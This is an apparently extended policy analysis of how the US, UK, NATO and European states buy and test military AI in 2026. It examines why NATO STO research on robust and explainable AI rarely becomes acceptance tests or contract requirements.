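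The Pentagon also has guidance on testing, including its 2025 guide to testing during development. The purchasing process determines whether a buyer has to use this guidance. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) works through a scenario on the Pentagon's special pathway for buying software and finds that responsible-AI guidance isn't built into the pathway's mandatory documents or reviews. A program manager could therefore complete the official steps without opening the toolkit.

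### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy. Its central instruction is "speed wins". Officials are to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and make the ability to do so a primary criterion when they buy models. They should also remove "blockers" in areas including testing, certification, data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't set by law.

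The strategy also changes what the department means by responsible AI. Its section on the subject rejects "ideological 'tuning'" and tells buyers to choose models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work. It does not mention error rates or explanations. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to permit "any lawful use". Defense One covered the strategy under the title *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

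GenAI.mil is a project to give the department's three million staff access to leading AI models. Some of the requirements for its models are public, which is rare for a military AI system. They include the 30-day deadline and a benchmark for "objectivity", and neither comes from any identifiable STO finding. The strategy also orders measurements of how much people use AI and how it affects missions. Usage is a poor measure of accuracy, since staff may rely heavily on a tool without noticing its mistakes. Well-designed measurements of mission impact could reveal those mistakes.

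Five months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave assurance a more prominent place. It calls for faster adoption, but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That definition covers a classifier trained in summer and used in snow.

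The memorandum also required an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI within 120 days, by 3 October. White House officials are to review these methods before any publication, and some may remain classified. If buyers have to use the methods, and the methods include tests in unfamiliar conditions, American policy could make robustness a firmer requirement than the toolkit did.

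In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's four themes, including assurance, to become contract requirements. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) gives more weight to the overall shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Both readings fit the memorandum, and much will depend on whether the Barrier Removal Board can waive the new tests.

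It is uncertain how much of the old toolkit survives. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the toolkit had added ways to show compliance with President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance, and the January strategy ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line. Engineers can still use the toolkit's open-source software because the Pentagon never owned most of it.

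### The case for speed

The American strategy concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and the argument has some force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has emphasised that the department has used too little AI in the past, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Delay can also harm soldiers if they go without a tool that would have warned them of an attack. Newer models are often more accurate, so a slow approval process can keep a worse model in service.

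Suppose the classifier now in service misses 10 of every 100 tanks, while a new version misses four. There is also a probability p that the new version has a hidden fault and misses 50. On average, the new version would miss

4(1 − p) + 50p = 4 + 46p

tanks in every 100. This is less than 10 as long as p is below about 13%. If engineers put the chance of such a fault at 2%, the average is 4.9, and waiting six months for a long series of tests would probably cost lives.

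However, an average understates the danger if an enemy discovers the fault, because every unit with the new version would have it at the same time. Engineers may also have little basis for choosing 2% over 20%.

A short test would remove much of the disagreement. The buyer could show the new version photographs of ten tanks in the conditions that cause the fault and accept it if it missed at most one. A faulty version would fail about 99% of the time, while a sound one would pass about 94% of the time. Once the photographs are ready, the test might take a few minutes. The hard part is knowing which conditions to photograph, and research on robustness can provide that knowledge.

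Clear tests could speed up adoption, because an official who knew in advance which evidence would be enough could approve a good product sooner. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes slow adoption in the Pentagon partly to uncertainty about testing, assurance and requirements. It proposes building each approval around explicit claims about a system and keeping the evidence up to date while the system is in service.

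Congress can also slow the department down where it thinks this is necessary. Annett and Giordano point to provisions on AI governance and model assessment in the 2026 defence bill. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements that Congress has made law.

### Dutch and German routes

The Dutch defence ministry has promised parliament that it will validate the outputs of AI models before operational use. This would amount to an acceptance test if the ministry refused models that failed. For now, the promise is a political commitment, which doesn't by itself oblige a supplier to do anything.

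The ministry could easily find someone to help design the test, perhaps at the Dutch aerospace research centre that released the prize-winning robustness paper. The public exchange doesn't show whether the centre's advice influenced the ministry's promise or whether the ministry was only responding to parliament's questions about Palantir.

Buyers in Germany may find as much useful research in the car industry as in NATO. KI Wissen, a German project on automated driving, combined machine learning with explicit knowledge to make it easier to explain how automated vehicles recognise pedestrians and other objects. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, argues that similar methods could help people review how a military system has classified a threat. It also suggests creating a new, dated assurance record whenever a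 supplier changes the software.

The dated record would be useful almost anywhere because it would show which version had passed the winter test. The methods from driving need more adaptation because driving systems rarely encounter people who disguise themselves to deceive them. The August 2026 white paper still presents this transfer as a proposal.

### Buying across the Atlantic

Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder of the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank, argue that European governments can no longer assume that weapons with AI from the United States will follow the principles all the allies agreed. Their November 2026 brief describes a cultural gap in which the United States increasingly puts speed first while Europe concentrates on safe, transparent and accountable use (ICDS, 2026).

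The January strategy supports that view, but NSPM-11 complicates it. The American and British texts are similar on robustness. Both cover how AI behaves outside its intended conditions, and both call for verification. British buyers also want speed, as their three-month lane shows, and ICDS itself urges Europeans to deploy military AI faster. Some of Europe's stricter assurances are still only promises. The greater length of JSP 936 doesn't make a British buyer safer than an American one if the British contract contains no winter test.

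The texts differ more on explanation. Explainability is one of NATO's six principles, and British teams should design models that users can understand. NSPM-11 requires that people can monitor and correct a system, but doesn't mention explainability. A supplier that builds only for the Pentagon might therefore leave out a display of the model's uncertainty, and a European customer might have to pay extra for it.

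"Bias" also means different things in the United States and Britain. In American policy it now refers mainly to ideology in a model's answers. British teams must also look for skewed data that could cause harm, such as a set of photographs with very few vehicles from one region. A language model could pass an American objectivity benchmark and still translate one dialect badly.

Updates may cause the most practical trouble. Suppose an American supplier releases a new model every 30 days, while a British team needs 45 days to test each version and can test only one at a time. If the team always moves on to the newest version, it will skip every third release, and British soldiers will use models that are between 45 and 105 days old. American and British units could then get different labels for the same photograph. JSP 936 requires testing after an update, so the team can't skip the tests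 to keep up. It would do better to automate most of them or share the work with the Americans.

Sharing AI systems depends on access to the evidence behind them. Before Britain uses AI developed abroad, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) records a British minister confirming that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as the ministry's own. If the Pentagon waived a test of a classifier in snow, or ran the test but won't release the results, the British team has to run the test itself or accept the risk.

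The two sides also need different protection from suppliers. Under NSPM-11, American agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. European ministries share the concern about sudden changes, but a clause protecting the US government doesn't cover them. They would have to negotiate their own, preferably one that lets them keep using a tested version while they check the next.

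"Any lawful use" is also a problem because countries have different laws and policies. If a model has no built-in limit on a certain use, a European buyer who wants that limit will have to add it in separate software or in the operating instructions. That may be safer than relying on the model to refuse, since a simple rule is easier to test, but the buyer has to remember to ask for it before signing the contract.

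## Why findings do not reach systems in use

No public document shows an STO finding on explainable, robust or verified AI becoming a requirement, an acceptance test or a component of a fielded system. Secret transfers would not appear in public documents, so the gap between research and use may be smaller than it looks. Whatever gap is real has several possible explanations, some of which compete while others could all be true.

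### Nobody has to adopt a finding

A finding enters a contract only when an official puts it there, and officials mostly do the work their superiors assign and fund. No NATO body has a published duty to adopt STO findings, and NATO has no public budget for adopting them. Unless an unpublished duty or budget exists, most findings will stay in reports, however good they are.

*NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO)*, a Belgian guide from DIRS, lists the STO's three executive bodies, none of which buys equipment for armed forces. NATO acknowledged in its Rapid Adoption Action Plan that countries develop their military capabilities "almost entirely" by themselves, so even a NATO office with power over NATO's own purchases would have no control over most equipment.

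NATO's first AI strategy had a similar weakness, according to Simona Soare of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. In a post quoted by Army Technology, she wrote that the strategy had no dedicated funding and did not make clear how NATO and national innovation bodies would divide the work. Some NATO agencies feared that the strategy would take money from their own budgets.

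Money matters most between the end of the research and the start of a purchase. Suppose a task group reports that snow makes classifiers miss tanks. Before a buyer can use this finding, someone has to photograph tanks in snow, label the pictures and write the scoring rules, which might take two engineers three months. By then the scientists' employers have moved them to other work, and the buyer's project may not have begun.

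The Atlantic Council's *To adapt to today's security threats, NATO should prioritize the basics* recommends a NATO Defense Innovation Unit to maintain shared test facilities, align technical standards and guide prototypes into fielded systems. The recommendation makes most sense if no existing body does that job. The unit would help with findings that don't come as prototypes, such as a warning about snow, only if its staff also read research reports.

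The main objection is that people adopt useful things without being required to. Banks and security companies contribute voluntarily to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. An NCIA engineer with ten days to write an acceptance plan would probably welcome a free test that already worked. The lack of a duty to adopt findings therefore better explains why those that need further work go unused than why those that are ready to use do.

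### Three years of research and a six-month purchase

A task group typically runs for three years, but NATO bought Maven six months after outlining the requirement. A buyer can use only the results available when it writes its requirements and tests, so research that begins in response to a purchase will usually finish too late to inform it.

The STO, for example, released its study of meaningful human control on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. NATO had bought Maven, a platform that staff use for targeting, nearly ten months earlier. Maven's fast acquisition was not unusual. In UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*, a NATO official says that allies can acquire off-the-shelf commercial products in six to nine months. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, NATO and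 its members aim to spend about three months on market research and 12 on testing and integration.

But research doesn't have to start with a purchase. Snow hides a tank as well today as it did in 2015, so an old winter test could still work. What matters is how long a result stays useful. Suppose a group publishes a new test every three years, and each test stays useful for L years. The chance that a buyer who arrives at a random time finds a current test is

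L / 3 if L is less than 3, and 1 otherwise.

If a new test came out of each three-year study, a winter test for image classifiers that stayed valid for ten years would always be available, while a language-model test that newer models outgrew in nine months would be current only a quarter of the time. Delay therefore explains the gap between research and use much better for language models than for image classifiers. Small updates to language-model tests every few months would help more than finishing each three-year study slightly sooner.

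A buyer can also add a test after signing the contract. SHAPE's operators did user acceptance testing on Maven in July 2025, and the system reached an interim capability that December, according to NCIA. A robustness test ready by that summer could still have been part of acceptance testing, and a later one could have covered updates.

### Classifiers and language models

Many of the publicly described STO studies dealt with narrow models, which do one job, such as labelling vehicles or tracking objects. The platform in NATO's headquarters can also host language models, which answer questions on almost any subject. If tests for narrow models don't work on language models, much of the older research was of little use to the headquarters.

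In its revised AI strategy, NATO makes the same distinction, treating narrow AI and multi-purpose "frontier" models as different in risk and complexity. Tools of the second kind are already arriving. In 2025 NCIA added its first AI functions, including an assistant for operational planners, to one of NATO's shared military applications.

Suppose a planner asks such an assistant which bridges in a region can carry a 60-tonne tank. Ten can, and the assistant lists nine of them plus one that would collapse. It has found 90% of the strong bridges, and 90% of its list is correct. Those figures would be respectable for a classifier, but they give both mistakes equal weight, although listing the weak bridge could kill a crew and omitting the strong one may add an hour's detour. The planner might next ask about fuel or the weather, and the testers have prepared no answers to those questions.

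Some of the older methods still apply, though. Testers could add spelling mistakes to the assistant's source documents, or reorder them, and check whether it still named the same bridges, much as they could test an image classifier on photographs of a tank in snow. Armed forces also still use image classifiers, which the older research suits well. The mismatch therefore can't explain why there is no public case of that research reaching them either.

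### Reports without a test

A contract needs a measurable requirement, a way to test it and a consequence for failing. Most of the STO's public work on trustworthy AI consists of surveys, metrics and recommendations. A buyer in a hurry will probably leave this material out of the contract, or accept whatever test the supplier offers.

The technical evaluator of the STO's 2021 symposium judged that the prize-winning robustness paper contained no new methods, which gives this view some support. By contrast, a contract can name the published message protocol that the task group IST-176 used in its experiments.

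Scientists could fairly reply that pass marks are the buyer's business. Suppose a classifier gives an accurate probability p that a vehicle is a tank, and missing a tank is 50 times as costly as a false alarm. The classifier should raise the alarm whenever

50p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/51, or about 2%.

If missing a tank and raising a false alarm were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. How much worse one is than the other depends on what the soldiers are defending and how much ammunition they have, so scientists cannot determine it from the photographs. But a study can measure how many tanks the classifier misses and how many false alarms it raises at each threshold, in each kind of weather. A buyer could turn those measurements into a requirement in an afternoon, so omitting them is more serious than omitting a pass mark.

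Changes in procurement will affect which findings are useful. In the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, NATO and its members favour "problem-based procurement" over long lists of requirements. NCIA has begun to specify outcomes and limit the time for evaluating bids, which has cut some evaluations from months to weeks. A buyer who wants to find hidden vehicles in winter might receive offers for a camera with a classifier, a radar and a heat sensor. A research group could design a test in advance that hides 60 vehicles in a snowy field and counts how many each product finds. This test would apply to all three products, while a rule about noise in camera images would apply only to the camera.

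### Secrecy on both sides

Scientists improve a test by trying it on real systems and learning where those systems fail. Governments classify the systems and the records of their use, and companies keep their training data and the way their models work secret. Scientists therefore have to experiment on substitutes, and they may never hear when the real systems fail in use.

NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan advises members to consider paying for unclassified test environments so that newer suppliers can take part, which suggests that classification has been keeping some of them out. Even governments can have trouble getting access to the models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the US government decides which allies may use Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws. At first only a few countries, including the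 UK, could evaluate it, so a task group with members from 12 countries would have struggled to test it together.

Research may also become harder to share. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together legislators from member countries, planned a 2026 report on how to keep allied research from helping China's defence industry. The report was to cover how to balance that protection with academic freedom and rapid adoption.

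However, secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to learning from failures in real use than to testing. A tester can count a classifier's mistakes without knowing how it works, and needs only permission to submit 59 photographs and record the answers. Many STO scientists work for defence laboratories, and some STO reports are classified. SHAPE named Mistral AI and Meta as examples of companies whose models Maven can use, and both have released models that anyone can download and test.

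### What leaders asked for in Ankara

If leaders ask for speed and nobody asks how well a product was tested, officials who are short of time will cut the testing. NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, spoke of a "tech race" when the alliance launched its adoption plan (Euronews, 2025). American policy gives speed even higher priority, and some European experts worry about how this will affect the weapons Europe buys from the United States.

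The declaration that NATO issued in Ankara in July 2026 is the clearest recent statement of what its leaders wanted. AI appears once in the six paragraphs, at the end of the third: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." The leaders were describing work already under way, but they gave no deadline, budget or responsible body for it, although in the next paragraph they pledged €70 billion in military support for Ukraine in 2026. They called the models "powerful", which describes capability rather than reliability, and did not mention testing, verification or the Principles of Responsible Use anywhere in the declaration.

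The leaders' failure to mention tests for AI doesn't show that they wanted untested AI, since they didn't mention tests for precision strike or missile defence either. But armed forces have tested missiles for decades under established rules, while NATO apparently hasn't finished its certification standard for AI, so it is safer for leaders to take testing for granted with missiles than with AI.

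In a longer document from the same summit, NATO did mention rapid procurement of "tested solutions", and the allies promised to help new suppliers with certification. They also published their first list of areas where they want innovation: large land formations, air and missile defence, deep strike, medical evacuation and logistics. These are military tasks, so it isn't surprising that the list leaves out ways of testing AI. But a company with a better robustness test would find nothing in the list to suggest that the allies want to buy it.

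The Rapid Adoption Action Plan sets a target for speed, 24 months, but none for reliability. Showing a minister that a classifier works in snow takes longer than showing that it arrived in 20 months, and the minister may not ask. The plan does have safeguards. NATO and its members kept the Principles of Responsible Use, and the risks they agreed to accept are "acquisition and procedural" ones, such as paying for a product that turns out not to work. The official who spoke to UK Defence Journal denied that shorter timelines meant giving soldiers risky technology.

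Systems can be tested and still sold quickly, and at NATO's range in Latvia testing is a step towards a sale. In March 2026, 17 companies tested drones and counter-drone systems there in live conditions. Shortly before a second campaign at the range, NATO planned to award its first innovation badges by September, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*.

The gap between research and the systems in use is also older than the pressure for speed. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes European governments as long hampered by rigid procurement cycles and a fear of risk. Haste therefore can't explain why those governments didn't use findings from the 2010s, although they were buying much less AI then.

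### Whether there is a gap to explain

All six explanations assume that the research mostly isn't reaching users, or that it ought to. Both assumptions are open to challenge.

A lot of research may reach users through scientists who return from a task group to a laboratory that advises buyers. Such transfers could be common yet leave no public record if the advice is spoken, the system is secret and the contract cites nobody. There is some evidence of the contacts this would require. AI experts on an STO project to survey emerging technology visited NCIA's AI laboratories in The Hague and saw how AI can be trained on NATO data, according to *NATO Launches Strategic AI Initiative for Horizon scanning*.

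A visit gives people an opportunity to pass on findings but doesn't show that they did. The idea that findings spread this way is consistent with almost any public record, so someone with access to more than the public record would have to check it. Researchers could interview 30 randomly chosen officials who had written requirements for AI. If none could trace any requirement to STO work, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such officials could, since 0.9 to the power of 30 is about 0.04. They could publish this result without naming any system. The interviews would still miss cases where an official had forgotten, or never knew, where an idea came from.

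A defender of the STO could also argue that contracts are the wrong measure of success. Countries choose and pay for the studies, then use what they learn to make their own decisions. If a ministry decides against buying an unreliable classifier because of a study, the study has saved money and perhaps lives without producing a fielded system.

This is a strong defence of the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO), but the STO describes its own work more ambitiously. *NATO Science and Technology (STO) Key Publications* gives its mission as generating, sharing and exploiting knowledge, and the STO has called its research programme its main contribution to developing military capabilities. Practical use is therefore part of its purpose, even if others are responsible for buying the systems. If soldiers are using a classifier that nobody tested in snow, the fact that the scientists did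 their part does not make those soldiers safer.

Suppliers may already have done equivalent work. A large AI company has more engineers, computers and users than any task group, and its researchers read the same academic papers. Stanciuc reports that Claude Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours in a US government test, so some of the strongest tools for checking software now come from companies. The NATO official quoted by UK Defence Journal wanted rapid adoption to focus on proven commercial technology where possible. If a product is proven, the buyer may lose little by ignoring the STO's research.

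Buyers need to know what a supplier's system has been proven to do. A company that sells mainly to banks may have no photographs of tanks under camouflage nets to test its system on, and any supplier can choose which test results to show. If buyers asked for the full test records, they could see how much of the STO's work the suppliers had duplicated.

Finally, some methods may not have been worth adopting. Suppose an analyst checks 360 photographs an hour and labels 90% correctly. A tool that explains the classifier's suggestions raises this to 92% but doubles the time each photograph takes, so the number of correct labels per hour falls from 324 to about 166. Unless each mistake did very serious harm, a sensible buyer would refuse the tool.

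In 2024 NATO wrote that it needed to better understand how mature the available testing and certification services were. This fits the idea that proven methods were scarce, although NATO was writing about services in general and not the STO's methods. Evidence that buyers had tried STO methods and rejected them would support this idea, but none is public. If buyers had never heard of the methods, a better explanation would be that no one was responsible for passing them on.

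### What auditors and legislators have looked at

The International Board of Auditors for NATO (IBAN) doesn't appear to have published a study of who used the STO's AI research. The closest it has come is an audit of projects that all the allies fund together, including airfields, military vehicles and software, reported in *IBAN Performance Audit Report on the Assessment of Outcomes and Benefits* (2018). IBAN found in 2017 that NATO had no procedure for assessing what completed projects had achieved, and nobody accountable for finding out. The people involved didn't consistently identify lessons either.

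The auditors found so little information that they had to carry out their own case studies of seven sets of equipment and facilities, with mixed results. They also explained why delivering equipment isn't enough. The programme can build a radar station and give its operators some initial training, but the station won't help defend airspace unless a command also supplies staff, keeps training them and decides how to use the radar. Similarly, someone has to run an AI test each time the model changes.

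This is the best available evidence that responsibility is the problem. If nobody had to find out whether a radar had improved air defence, probably nobody had to find out whether a research finding had improved a classifier. The same weakness affected airfields and vehicles, so it is not specific to AI.

The evidence is indirect, however, because the auditors studied whether NATO assessed its projects, not whether it adopted research. It also predates the model NATO adopted in 2018 for managing these projects, which may have fixed some of the faults. A group of senior experts reviewed the same system at about the time of the audit. *NATO Governance and Delivery of Commonly Funded Capabilities* reports that the group wanted NATO to keep making decisions by consensus but delegate project management and accountability.

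Later audits provide little evidence of whether it did. According to NATO's *IBAN Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025), the board issued one performance audit in 2024, on military exercises, and its findings are classified. At the end of that year, 39% of the auditors' posts were vacant. The STO isn't among the six subjects the board lists as most important for performance audits.

The auditors examined the STO's accounts for 2023 and objected that its maritime research centre had committed €3.4 million to maintaining its two ships without a competition or a waiver. The public thus knows more about how the STO paid for ship maintenance than about who used its research. The auditors could also examine who used it. Their *IBAN Special Report to Council on the Science for Peace and Security* (2015) reviewed another NATO research programme to give member countries assurance about its work.

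Legislators have focused on companies. The science committee of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly planned a 2026 report on the "valley of death", the period between building a prototype and winning long-term government contracts, when many start-ups struggle. The committee attributed much of the difficulty to a lack of flexible funding. Wilton Park, a British policy forum, uses the same phrase for the gap between pilot projects and production, and also stresses the difficulty of integrating new software into armed forces' existing equipment. GAO, the US government's auditor, had earlier found a similar shortage of money for the last stages of development.

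These obstacles affect all kinds of defence technology, so AI could have trouble moving from research into use even if it were no harder to test than a radio. But findings are harder to get adopted than products. The founders of a struggling start-up need a contract to pay their staff, so they will keep calling the ministry. When a task group ends, its members return to other jobs, and they earn nothing if a buyer adopts their winter test.

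*Adapting, not copying* (Lappas, 2025) finds that developers of new technology have stronger formal links to military planners in the United States than in the EU. If those links are decisive, American forces should use more research than European forces do. GAO's count of 545 transitions in three years is consistent with that, but there is no comparable European figure.

### Telling the explanations apart

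The best test of each explanation is a case where the supposed cause is absent. European purchases were mostly slow before 2025, but there is no public sign that slower buyers used more of the research on AI. This is some evidence against the explanations that buyers are under pressure to move fast and that studies take too long. The mismatch between the research and language models does not arise with image classifiers, yet there is no public case of findings being successfully applied to those. ATLAS was public, ready to use and maintained by MITRE, and it has spread further than almost anything else described here, which suggests that these conditions help.

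These comparisons involve few cases, and secrecy affects all of them, but they point mainly to two causes that reinforce each other: findings need more work before a buyer can use them, and nobody has the job of doing that work. Haste and the arrival of language models have probably made the problem worse since 2025. For each explanation, the table lists the evidence that would weaken it and the kinds of research it applies to.

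| Explanation | What would count against it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to adopt findings | An office gets the duty and the money, and findings still go unused | All defence research |
| Studies take too long | Buyers ignore findings published years before a purchase as often as late ones | All, but most of all fast-changing software |
| Studies covered the wrong kind of model | Buyers of classifiers ignore research on classifiers too | AI only |
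| Reports lack usable tests | Buyers ignore complete, ready-made tests | All, though older fields have more standard tests |
| Secrecy blocks testing and feedback | Scientists with full access have no more influence than others | All; hidden training data is mainly an AI problem |
| Leaders reward speed | Slow projects use no more findings than fast ones | All |
| Transfers are hidden | Interviewers with clearances find no trace of them | All |
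| The STO's job is to advise | Ministries can't name a decision that the advice changed | All |
| Suppliers do the same work | Independent testers find faults that STO research had described and suppliers had missed | Mainly AI and other commercial technology |
| The methods weren't good enough | A method succeeds in realistic trials and buyers still ignore it | All, but especially young fields such as AI |

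A framework for assessing language models may soon help show why findings do not reach systems in use. If the STO task group SAS-SCI-207 publishes it, buyers may have a ready-made test for the kind of model that NATO's headquarters are now adopting. If NCIA's engineers know about the framework and have time to use it, but leave it out of their next AI tenders, neither the wrong kind of model nor a missing test will explain the omission. The fact that nobody has a duty to adopt the framework will then look much more important, unless the engineers can show that they tried it and found something better.
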